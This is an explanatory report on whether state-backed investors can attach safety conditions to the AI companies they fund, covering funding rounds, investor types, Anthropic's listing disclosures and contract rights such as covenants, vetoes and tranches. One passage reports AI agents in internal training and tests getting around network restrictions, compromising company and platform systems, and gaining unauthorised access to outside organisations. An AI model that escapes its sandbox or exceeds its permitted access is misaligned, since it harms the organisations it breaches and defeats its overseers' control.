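# Can public co-investors attach safety conditions to the AI companies they fund?

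## What is a public co-investor, and what would a safety condition be?

A public co-investor is a state-owned or state-funded investor that puts money into a company alongside private investors. Oil exporters save part of their revenue in sovereign wealth funds, which invest it for later generations. Germany, Brazil and Canada own development banks that finance industry, housing or infrastructure at home. Sovereign wealth funds passed $15 trillion in assets in December 2025, according to Shah's *Inside the world's most powerful investors*, and the IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) puts the assets of national development banks at $20.2 trillion. Only a small share of that money buys stakes in young technology companies, but AI developers now receive some of it.

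A government that funds a private firm can ask for something in return. This is usually called conditionality, meaning that the money depends on what the recipient does before or after payment. One example is a safety condition, a contract term that obliges an AI company to follow a safety practice, submit to checks or share decisions about risk. The conditions a public investor could ask for depend a good deal on what it buys and which agreements it signs.

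### How a funding round works

Young companies that cannot cover their costs from sales raise money in rounds. In each round, the company sells new shares to a group of investors. Raising money by selling shares in the business is called equity finance (British Business Bank, *Equity Financing*). The buyer can take a minority stake, meaning less than half of the company, so the founders need not give up control.

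The alternative is a loan, which the company pays back with interest while its owners keep all their shares. The lender protects itself with covenants, which are the company's promises to do or not do something, and it can usually demand early repayment if the company breaks one. A shareholder has no repayment to demand, but it has a share in any gain and whatever rights it has negotiated. The UK Department for Business and Trade (DBT) explains in *The early stage equity finance journey of potential high growth companies* that young high-growth firms have no trading record or collateral, so private lenders generally turn them down.

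A lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms with the founders, and the other investors join on those terms. The lead investor usually writes the largest cheque and often takes a seat on the board. DBT found that venture capital firms often invest together because they can share the risk and rely on each other's judgement of the company.

Suppose an AI company and its lead investor agree that the company is worth £150m before a funding round, and it raises £50m. The £150m is the pre-money valuation, and the £200m total is the post-money valuation. If the company had 15 million shares, each is worth £10, and it issues 5 million new ones. A public fund that invests £10m gets 1 million of the 20 million shares, or 5%. The existing owners' 15 million shares now make up 75% of the company instead of all of it, which is called dilution. The public fund can be diluted too. If the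 company issues another 5 million shares a year later and the fund buys none, its stake falls from 5% to 4%.

A shareholder with 5% can decide almost nothing by voting, so investors bargain for rights that do not depend on the size of their stake. The British Business Bank's *What is a Term sheet?* lists the common ones as board seats and vetoes over matters such as issuing new shares or hiring and firing senior executives. Investors often hold these vetoes jointly. In the example, the public fund supplied a fifth of the new money, so it would have a fifth of the say over a veto shared by the round's investors, and it would need its own veto to block a decision alone.

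The investors and the company negotiate over the term sheet, a short outline of the deal. Most of it is not legally binding, but some clauses are, such as confidentiality and a promise not to negotiate with rival investors for a period, typically 30 to 90 days. The binding contracts come at closing, when the parties sign and the money moves. In Britain there are three main ones. Under the subscription agreement, the investors buy the new shares. The shareholders' agreement governs how the owners and the company deal with each other afterwards. The articles of association are the company's constitution. UK Private Capital, the industry's trade body, publishes standard versions in *Model Documents For Early Stage Investments* so that the parties can spend their time on whatever is particular to the deal. A safety condition would be particular to the deal, and a public fund that first raised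 it after the term sheet was agreed would be reopening terms already settled.

American funding rounds use a similar set, the *Model Legal Documents* from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). Its recent revision added terms for paying in tranches, where investors release part of the money on a set date or when the company reaches a milestone. Milestones are normally commercial or technical, but the mechanism would also allow a completed safety audit to be one.

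### Types of public investor

Public investors differ in whose money they manage and in what their governments tell them to do with it.

| Type | Whose money | Task | Usual investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | National savings: resource revenue, budget surpluses, currency reserves | Long-term financial return, sometimes also development at home | Listed shares and bonds, some private companies |
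| State investment bank | Borrowing with state backing, or budget money | A policy goal, mostly at home | Loans, some equity |
| Development finance institution | Capital from one or more governments, plus borrowing | Private-sector growth in poorer countries | Loans and minority stakes |
| Government venture fund | Budget money | Growth of young technology firms, or technology that an agency needs | Minority stakes beside private investors |

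The boundaries between types of public co-investor are loose. Ireland's Strategic Investment Fund is a sovereign wealth fund that must invest commercially and also support the Irish economy. The British Business Bank is a state investment bank that backs about one in seven UK equity deals, by DBT's count. It usually invests in venture funds, which then pick the companies, whereas the UK's new Sovereign AI fund buys into AI companies directly, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*. Development finance institutions have the most developed system of conditions, especially the International Finance Corporation, whose clients agree to meet its Performance Standards on environmental and social risk.

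Saule Omarova, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an institution's form largely determines what state capital can do. Her *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* describes three models, using one country to illustrate each. She judges them as tools of industrial policy, but the same institutional features affect whether an investor could attach a safety condition.

The Norwegian state invests its petroleum income abroad through a fund. The finance ministry pays the income into an account at the central bank, which invests it. The fund has grown to about $2.2 trillion and owns almost 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Since it has no bondholders to repay, it can wait for results. It votes at shareholder meetings (about 11,000 of them in 2024, according to Shah), publishes its expectations of companies and excludes some companies on ethical grounds. It also holds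 talks with individual companies that can last years, and Omarova credits such talks with persuading the Italian oil company Eni to end its onshore operations in the Niger Delta. But the fund mostly buys shares that are already trading. In those purchases, the company receives no money from the fund and signs no contract with it, so the fund has nothing to attach a condition to. It can press a company after buying its shares, or choose not to buy them.

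Germany's KfW is the financier, a bank owned 80% by the federal government and 20% by the German states. It raises most of its money by selling bonds with a federal guarantee, and its assets exceeded €560bn at the end of 2023. KfW has long experience with conditions. Its energy-efficiency programmes give low-interest loans to owners who renovate or build to higher standards, and write off part of the debt. However, most KfW loans pass through commercial banks, and its subsidiary KfW Capital invests in venture funds, so a fund manager would have to pass on any safety condition from KfW Capital to an AI company. Omarova cautions that a bank that must service its bonds will lean towards projects that earn money soon, although she thinks this has done little visible harm at KfW.

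Singapore's Temasek is an example of the entrepreneur type. The government set it up in 1974 with shares in 35 state-controlled companies, and the finance ministry is still its only shareholder. Its portfolio was worth S$434bn in March 2025, with 49% in unlisted assets. Temasek buys directly, negotiates its own terms and sometimes takes control, so it is in the same position as the investors in the funding round above. Omarova puts In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the US intelligence agencies, in the same category. Temasek's mandate would make it harder to attach a safety condition, because it describes itself as a commercial company, and neither Singapore's president nor the ministry takes part in its investment decisions. It would probably have to defend the condition as a way to protect long-term returns.

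### Three kinds of safety condition

Some safety conditions require specific practices. An AI company might promise to test every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, or to keep experimental AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) off the live internet.

Other safety conditions let outsiders check a developer's claims. The fullest version is an audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. An investment contract might require an annual audit, with the full report going to the board and a summary to investors.

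The remaining kind is a governance right, which gives the public investor a part in the decision itself. The investor might appoint a director whose consent the company needs before it releases a model that failed a safety test. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still helps. They write that independent evaluators of AI companies today can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A director with a veto could, but only if someone told the director about the problem in time, so a governance right without a check is weaker than it looks.

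Going by the list that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, these conditions are meant to prevent four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse of AI systems, for instance in cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the systems; theft of models or user data; and social harms such as addiction or encouraging self-harm.

Unintended behaviour, which is on that list, has already occurred. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated panel's brief, report that between May and July 2026 AI agents in internal training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All of this happened during training or testing,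 so a safety condition that applied only to product releases would have missed it. A duty to report alone would not have helped much at first either, because OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

### Where safety conditions fit among conditions on public money

Economists have studied conditions on public support mostly in industrial policy, where governments try to steer the make-up of the economy. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) describe deals in which a firm changes its behaviour in return for a public benefit, such as a grant, a loan or an equity investment. They exclude behaviour that the benefit itself rewards. Exporting more in response to an export subsidy is therefore not a condition, but a requirement that the exporter also train its workers or cut its emissions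 is, and the firm may regard it as an extra cost. By this definition, requiring an AI company to hold back a model until an auditor has finished is a condition, but requiring it to spend the money on developing AI is not.

An ex-ante condition requires the firm to act before it gets the money, such as by publishing a safety policy. An ex-post condition applies afterwards, such as a requirement for yearly audits. In either case, Mazzucato and Rodrik ask whether the firm did something it would not have done anyway. An AI company that already tests its models changes little when it signs a covenant to keep testing them, but the covenant would matter later if competition tempted the company to stop.

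Their taxonomy sorts conditions along four dimensions. The most basic is the behaviour the government targets. It may want fair and affordable access to the product, a share of the profits, reinvestment of the profits in research or training, or what they call directionality, which means steering the firm towards a socially desirable goal such as net-zero emissions. Safety conditions belong under directionality. They could conflict with an access condition, since a government may want a model to be widely available but its most dangerous abilities restricted.

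The taxonomy also distinguishes fixed conditions, which are the same for every recipient, from negotiated ones. KfW's energy standards are fixed. A safety condition would be negotiated as part of the funding round, unless the public investor put a standard clause into all its deals. Another dimension is how the state and the firm share risks and rewards. Equity largely settles this, because a shareholder gains and loses with the company.

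The last dimension is measurement, meaning what counts as compliance and who checks it. Compliance with safety conditions can be harder to check than compliance with other kinds. The US CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, restricts recipients from materially expanding chip manufacturing in "countries of concern", as Julia Pamilih notes in a commentary on the taxonomy. A new factory is hard to hide, but it is much harder to see from outside whether a company tested an AI model thoroughly. Vishnu Venugopalan, reviewing the taxonomy's 2026 journal version, concludes from its cases that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. That is plausible, but Mazzucato and Rodrik aimed to describe the variety of conditions and did not measure their causal effects.

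*Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025) offers a classification that fits AI better, placing conditions on a scale from hard-coded to soft-coded. Hard-coded conditions, such as safety standards, set requirements that the state can monitor directly. Soft-coded conditions change how the company is run or what it must disclose, for instance through public shareholding or independent directors. Safety practices are therefore mostly hard-coded and governance rights soft-coded, with checks somewhere between. Bulfone and colleagues consider soft-coded conditions harder to enforce and often more contentious, but useful in frontier industries where nobody yet knows the right benchmarks. This applies to AI, because a contract drafted in 2026 cannot specify the tests that a 2030 model should pass, but a director appointed in 2026 can still ask about those tests later.

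### How a condition differs from a law, a purchase and a grant

The same requirement, say an independent audit before each major release, could reach an AI company by four routes.

A safety condition imposed as a regulation would bind every company within the law's scope, whether or not the company took public money, and the state could punish a breach. Voluntary codes are similar but don't compel companies to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act as non-binding and names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the developers that have signed it.

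If the audit were a procurement term, the government would demand it as a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend this route, with the strictest requirements for systems used in health and defence. Governments have a lot of leverage as buyers, since together they spend about $13 trillion a year on goods and services, according to the IMF. But a company that does not want the contract can ignore the term. It also may not cover a model that the company uses only in its own laboratory, because a buyer is mainly concerned with the product it is buying.

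A grant rule applies to a project. The UK runs a *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* alongside its equity fund. A grant-giver can ask how the recipient spent the money and can withhold the next payment, but unlike an equity investor, it owns no part of the company, and its influence normally weakens once the project ends.

A condition of investment binds only the company that signs it. It can cover the whole company, including its laboratories, internal tests and board. The contract determines how long the condition lasts. It can run for as long as the investor holds shares, but an audit right that belongs only to the public fund will usually end when the fund sells them.

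## Which public investors own parts of AI companies, and what do they ask for?

Public investors from Singapore, Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have bought stakes in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Britain and France have put public money into younger domestic AI firms. The British fund has published a good deal about what it offers and a little about what it expects in return, which does not include safety. The Gulf and Singaporean investors disclose much less. Shareholders' agreements in private companies are normally confidential, so investors may have obtained safety conditions that were never published.

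### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched its Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 with £500m, and the fund's website now gives its size as over £600m. It invests £1m to £10m at a time, in companies from their earliest funding onwards. On its website, the fund promises founders "Market terms. Market speed." Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) adds that the fund invests alongside private co-investors and has delegated authority, which lets it approve deals quickly.

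A public fund that invests on market terms takes roughly the same rights as a private venture investor in the same round. A safety condition would easily fit those terms if the private co-investors wanted it too. If only the public fund wanted it, the founders could fairly object that the fund had promised market terms on its website.

When the Sovereign AI fund launched, the law firm Bristows wrote in *State capital meets supercomputing* that it was not yet clear what terms the fund would seek, and that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* covers conditions to keep companies in the UK, what happens if one moves abroad, due diligence and copyright, but none of its questions is about safety.

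Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* contains the clearest published expectation. Companies that receive equity investment or supercomputer time undergo due diligence, and the fund expects them to comply with all applicable laws, including UK copyright law. This is barely a condition by Mazzucato and Rodrik's test, because the companies must obey the law anyway. The due diligence could include questions about safety, but it happens before the investment, and the answers would bind the company afterwards only if they went into the contract.

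The fund also gives selected startups up to 1 million free hours of processor time on national supercomputers. When the UK government announced the first six recipients in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, it disclosed that it had agreed rights of first refusal with some of them in return for that time. A right of first refusal lets its holder take up an investment opportunity before the company offers it to others. The stated purpose was to give the public a share of the value that its computers help create.

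The fund judged applicants for computer time on four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, technical quality, growth prospects and need for computing power. Safety was not one of them, although some winners work in areas where it matters. Twig Bio is developing an AI model for designing microbial strains, Cosine builds coding agents for defence and national security, and Cursive is working on agents that keep learning while people use them. A condition on computer time might be easier to enforce than one on equity. Companies use their hours over several months on machines the state provides, so the state could stop the allocation if a company skipped an agreed test. Once the fund has paid for its shares, it has nothing comparable to withhold.

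The fund's strategy treats safety as an area to invest in, with "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among its six priority sectors. The fund argues that Britain can define the conditions under which people trust AI models, even if it does not build every model. Its £100m procurement scheme includes a challenge to develop better ways of managing the risks of AI agents. This spending could help create the auditors and testing tools that a safety condition needs, but it does not oblige the fund's other companies to use them.

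According to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, some of the fund's staff were to come from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The article also says that the fund's chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. Staff from the institute would know what a good safety test looks like and could help to write one into a contract. But neither the fund's strategy nor its description of what it offers companies requires them to let the institute test their models.

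The fund's first equity investment was in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chip work together. In May it backed Ineffable Intelligence, which develops new learning algorithms, and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The British Business Bank also invested in Ineffable. In November the fund and the bank both backed the chip designer Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Later that month the fund invested in the defence company Agon alongside another public investor, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). Public investors that join the same round could ask for the same condition and have more influence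 than either would alone.

The Fractile deal also shows how small the fund's stakes can be. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cites a Telegraph report that the round valued the company at about £4.8bn. At that valuation, £10m buys roughly 0.2% of the shares. The Telegraph also reported that the fund was investing hundreds of millions of pounds, which is above its published limit. Unless the fund made a large exception, that figure may include other investors' money.

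### Singapore and the Gulf in frontier developers

Frontier developers raise far more money than the British fund has. The public investor with the best-documented stake in one is GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. It has invested in Anthropic in three successive funding rounds:

| Anthropic round | Amount raised | Valuation | GIC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Investor |
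| Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Led the round with Coatue |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | One of six co-leads |

GIC reportedly invested more than $4.5bn in total and owned about 1% of Anthropic after the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from TechCrunch, which attributed them to an unnamed person familiar with GIC's finances. They imply that GIC supplied about 4% of the $108bn that Anthropic raised in the three rounds.

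The February round gave GIC its best opportunity to ask for a safety condition. As one of two leads, it would normally have helped to negotiate the terms, and GIC (2026) announced the deal as its lead investment. Yet the whole round, $30bn at a $380bn valuation, bought less than 8% of Anthropic. The reasons GIC has given for investing are commercial. Its head of technology investments told TechCrunch about the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the announcement covered research, products and infrastructure. GIC intends to keep its shares after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), so it will have time to raise safety questions as a shareholder.

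Abu Dhabi set up MGX to invest in AI, and MGX has put money into both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. GIC (2026) lists MGX and Singapore's Temasek as significant investors in Anthropic's May round but does not give their amounts. MGX's stake was large enough that *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) singles it out among those who gained from the listing. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, has also invested in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company HUMAIN has bought into xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Unlike the others, HUMAIN is itself an AI business, so a stake may also bring it a supplier, a customer or access to technology.

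### What Anthropic's listing disclosed about investors' rights

Companies that list on an American stock exchange must publish a prospectus and their important contracts. Anthropic's filing is therefore a rare view of what owning part of a frontier developer entitles an investor to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company has five classes of share:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
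|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few matters only | No |

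Anthropic created the trust to keep the company's management in line with its public purpose, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats by themselves. The trustees choose their own successors. Outside investors therefore cannot elect a director against the wishes of the founders and the trust.

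If GIC holds ordinary Class A shares, its 1% of Anthropic gives it roughly 0.7% of the general vote. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, but all of it was in Class N shares, which have no vote.

An investor can still negotiate a board seat by contract before a company lists. *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters article published by KSL, profiles 15 backers and lists board representation only for the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Spark led a $450m round in May 2023. GIC later invested about ten times as much as that entire round raised, but the article mentions no board seat for it. This suggests that investing early gave an investor more influence than investing a larger sum, although a short article could easily omit an observer's seat or a private agreement.

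Information rights are harder to establish. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the documents filed with the prospectus include an investors' rights agreement. In American venture deals, such agreements usually entitle the larger investors to regular financial reports until the company lists. After that, all shareholders rely on the same public filings. An investor that wanted confidential safety reports would need a separate promise that survives the listing.

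Anthropic's charter gives shareholders one possible way to raise safety concerns. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over this duty if they own at least $2m of its shares or 2% of the total, whichever is less. GIC's stake is worth billions, so it would qualify. But directors have wide discretion over how to balance these interests, and a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an agreed test or audit.

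Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers contain much firmer conditions, and all the disclosed ones are commercial. Google can tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42bn in notes (a form of loan) instead of rent payments. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, a difference of $400m a year on $10bn of notes.

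A frontier developer will therefore sign financing contracts that release money in stages and penalize breach, and the same mechanism could tie a payment to a safety audit. But such conditions last only while there is money left to pay. When Anthropic listed, Google and AMD bought $12.5bn of shares for cash, which reduced the conditional financing they had promised for later by the same amount. Zinner points out that Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions that would have applied to that financing.

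Even in these published contracts, Anthropic redacted some details, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Securities rules allow this for confidential information that is not material to investors. Since a company can withhold parts of a contract it must publish, outsiders have little chance of learning what a sovereign fund agreed with an unlisted company such as OpenAI.

### What other governments ask for

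Most governments that buy into technology companies at home want to keep them there. France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, is a shareholder in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The US government has taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in quantum-computing firms, and has held talks about taking one in OpenAI. Canada drew up an equity plan in 2026. Britain's Sovereign AI fund offers to pay the legal fees of foreign startups that become UK companies, as Travers Smith notes. Location is easier to ask for than safety, because a government can readily see where a company has its headquarters and laboratories, and voters can see the benefit.

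Some governments have also gained a say over specific decisions. The US government did this through a golden share in US Steel, which it received as a condition for approving the company's takeover, without having to invest.

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is closer to a safety condition because it came with an assurance agreement, which the two companies developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The case shows that governments can influence the security terms of an AI investment without supplying the money, though it isn't an example of a public co-investor attaching a condition, since Microsoft is a private company. The US government had bargaining power that a sovereign fund offering only money lacks, because G42 wanted American technology and the US controls exports of advanced chips.

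### How sovereign funds behave as shareholders

Sovereign wealth funds had been buying shares in companies for decades before they invested in AI, and economists have studied how other investors react. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, contains the best-known result. It measured how listed companies' share prices moved when a purchase was announced, relative to the movement expected from the wider market. Prices rose when a sovereign fund bought in, but by less than when a comparable private investor did, and this difference is the discount in the title.

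The discount remained after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of the companies and the deals, which suggests that it isn't just a result of sovereign funds choosing weaker companies. They also found larger discounts where a fund took a seat on the board, and where a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. They concluded that shareholders expect political influence to make a company less valuable. The companies' profitability and sales growth declined over the following three years, which is consistent with that expectation.

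If this pattern holds for AI, a sovereign fund that asks for a governance right may lower the value of its own investment, and the company's other shareholders have a reason to resist. That would help explain why a fund with a commercial mandate might prefer to stay passive. A published safety condition might worry investors less than a board seat does, because they can read in advance what the government may demand, but Bortolotti and his co-authors did not test this. They studied listed companies, whereas GIC and MGX bought their first shares in Anthropic while it was private. A safety condition could also raise a company's value if it prevented a serious accident.

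## Which contract rights could carry a safety condition?

Investors in private companies already have a standard set of contract rights, which they mostly use to protect their money. A safety condition would have to use the same rights. These rights take effect at different points in a deal, and a public fund that relies on the wrong one may have no power left once it has paid.

Court remedies limit what any of these rights can achieve. In England and the American states, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A fund usually loses nothing it can measure when its AI company skips a safety test, and the fund's shares may even rise if the model sells well. The people at risk from an unsafe model are mostly outsiders, and the fund cannot claim for their losses.

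The fund would therefore prefer a court order that forbids an act (an injunction) or compels one (specific performance). Judges grant these orders when damages would be inadequate, but they are more willing to forbid one defined act than to supervise a continuing activity. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make the Argyll group keep a loss-making supermarket open for the rest of its lease, partly because courts would have had to supervise the running of the business. A promise not to release a model before a test is finished is much easier to enforce than a promise to run a good safety programme.

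### Before the money moves

A condition precedent is something the company must do or show before the investor has to pay. Azure Power, an Indian solar company, sold shares to several development investors in 2015 and later published the contracts as part of its US stock listing. Under its *Subscription Agreement* (2015), an IFC investment vehicle would pay up to $50m for new preference shares once the company had met a list of conditions to the vehicle's reasonable satisfaction, or the vehicle had waived them. Azure Power's *CCPS Subscription Agreement* (2015), signed a month later with the French development finance institution Proparco, lets Proparco waive conditions at its sole discretion.

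An AI company's conditions might include a published safety policy or an independent test of its current model. The investor can enforce them without going to court by withholding its money. But the conditions have no effect after the fund pays, so a company could pass the test, take the money and never test again. The deadline may also leave little time for an audit that has not started. Both Azure Power contracts, for example, set a cut-off 30 days after signing. Co-investors who want to close the round will press the public fund to waive whatever is unfinished.

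Public investors that go through venture funds, as the British Business Bank and KfW Capital mostly do, have no contract with the AI company. They can still sign a side letter, a separate agreement with the fund's manager. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that development finance institutions often use side letters to opt out of investments that fail their environmental or social requirements, and that opting out often lowers their management fees. A similar right for AI safety would let a public bank keep its money out of a careless developer, although the fund could still invest other investors' money in it.

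At signing, the company also gives warranties, which are statements of fact that it guarantees. It might warrant that it has tested every model it has released for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the warranty is false, the investor can claim the difference between what it paid and what the shares were worth, and may be able to undo the purchase if the misstatement is serious. Azure Power also gave its investors an indemnity.

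Companies protect themselves by listing exceptions to their warranties in a disclosure schedule. Azure Power's schedule ran to more than 20 pages. A company that discloses that it never tested one of its models is not in breach, so the main safety benefit of a warranty is that the company has to write down the gaps. Founders may also offer a warranty only "so far as the company is aware", which gives the company a reason not to look for problems.

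### Promises and reports

A covenant can last for as long as the investor holds its shares. When the IFC and three affiliated funds bought into Net1, a South African payments company, in 2016, they signed a separate policy agreement with it. The recitals of Net1's *Exhibit 10.32* state that the investors had adopted policy requirements for their transactions and required the company to follow them. A public AI investor could likewise require the same safety promise from every company in its portfolio, which is easier to ask of founders because it does not imply distrust of them in particular.

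The covenant has to refer to some standard, and AI tests go out of date quickly. The IFC vehicle's contract with Azure Power tied the company to the Performance Standards of January 2012. Proparco's contract referred to the standards that applied "from time to time", so the obligation could change with them. An AI company would probably resist wording like Proparco's, since it would be agreeing to tests that nobody has written yet.

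A court might order a company to run one clearly described test, but if the promise were vaguer, the fund could only recover damages. Companies can also weaken a safety covenant when drafting it, for instance by promising only "reasonable efforts". Venture contracts commonly let a majority of the investors waive a promise on behalf of them all, so the public fund needs a clause under which only the fund can waive the safety covenant.

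Without a right to information, the fund may never learn of a breach. Proparco required a yearly environmental and social report from Azure Power, due no later than the audited accounts. The IFC uses a similar annual report, and under the terms in CapEdge's *Definitions for Exhibit C*, a company needs the IFC's consent to change the report's form, so it cannot remove questions on its own. A yearly report would be too slow for AI companies that release several models a year. A safety condition would need to require notice before each release and prompt notice of serious incidents.

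Judges can readily order a company to hand over an existing report, but they can do less if the company never wrote one. A company that runs fewer tests also has fewer results to disclose, so an information right works best alongside a covenant to test. An inspection right goes further by letting the fund or its experts see test records, question staff or use the model.

### Board seats and vetoes

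A director sees board papers, can question executives and votes, while an observer attends without a vote. If a company refuses to seat a director whom the investor is entitled to appoint, a court can order it to do so, but no court will tell the board how to vote. A director owes duties to the company as a whole, not to the fund that appointed them, and generally needs the company's permission to share confidential papers with the fund. Executives can bypass a safety-minded director without breaking any contract by treating model releases as a routine matter that never reaches the board.

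Owning more shares does not automatically bring a board seat or special information rights. In 2025 the US government took 9.9% of Intel for $8.9bn but got neither, and it agreed to generally vote with Intel's board (Iqbal 2026, *When the State Joins the Cap Table*).

A consent right, or veto, requires the company to get the investor's agreement before it takes a named action. It suits a safety condition well because the named action could be releasing a model that has failed or skipped an agreed test. Whether a company can validly grant such a veto depends on where it is incorporated. Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the validity of these vetoes was disputed for two years.

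The dispute concerned Moelis, an investment bank that gave its founder, Ken Moelis, consent rights over 18 categories of action just before its 2014 stock market listing. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), a shareholder challenged the agreement nearly nine years later. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In 2024 the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held the founder's vetoes invalid because they were in a side contract instead of the charter.

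Delaware's legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024. It lets a company sign a contract with shareholders that restricts what the company may do or requires someone's approval first. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the term must be one that the company could have put in its charter, and it must not violate other mandatory provisions of Delaware law.

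In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed the Moelis ruling. It held that the vetoes were at most voidable, so they stood unless someone challenged them in time, and this challenge came too late. The court did not decide whether such vetoes take too much power from the board, and Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure, Not Policy* points out that the question remains open under the common law. Commentators disagree about whether the statute is retroactive. Baker Donelson says it is, except for lawsuits already finished or pending, while Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate* says it is not. Either way, the statute covers contracts signed now.

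A public fund that buys shares in a Delaware AI company can therefore probably get a valid veto over model releases by contract. A Delaware charter can require a particular shareholder's consent to a business decision, so the term should pass the first limit. The statute also covers approvals by people other than shareholders, so the contract could require an outside testing body's consent before release and give the fund the right to enforce that requirement. The directors still owe fiduciary duties, so another shareholder could sue them for agreeing to a veto that harmed the company.

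The fund could ask for an injunction if it learned of a planned release in time. An injunction after the release would achieve much less, especially if the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because users would already have copies. The company's most likely way around a veto is to dispute what counts as a "release". It might call the launch a preview, give the model to a few large customers, or use it only inside its own laboratory. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic occurred inside their laboratories.

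### Holding money back and getting it back

An investor that pays in tranches can apply its conditions again before each payment. The Chancery Lane Project, a network of lawyers that drafts climate clauses for commercial contracts, offers a model for later payments. Before each one, the company must still have a sustainability standard that satisfies the investor, still employ a chief sustainability officer, and have had no material climate breach in the previous twelve months. An AI version could instead require a safety policy, a head of safety and a clean record on agreed tests. The IFC already does something similar for integrity, where its funding can depend on milestones in a compliance action plan, according to UNODC's *Contract remedies in IFC practice*.

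As with a condition precedent, the fund can withhold the money without going to court, and the company would have to sue to get it. The company might win if the breach was trivial and the clause required a material one. More often it would find another investor or wait. Companies can also reduce the fund's leverage during negotiations by asking for most of the money up front.

A clawback requires the company to return money already paid. It is common with grants and simple with loans. The IFC can demand prepayment of a loan when a borrower breaks its anti-corruption terms, and the World Bank Group can bar the borrower from future finance. Clawing back equity is harder because the money bought shares, so the fund has to give up the shares or justify keeping them as well as the money. English courts also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the investor's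 legitimate interest, although a public fund with a written safety mandate could make a good case that its interest goes beyond money.

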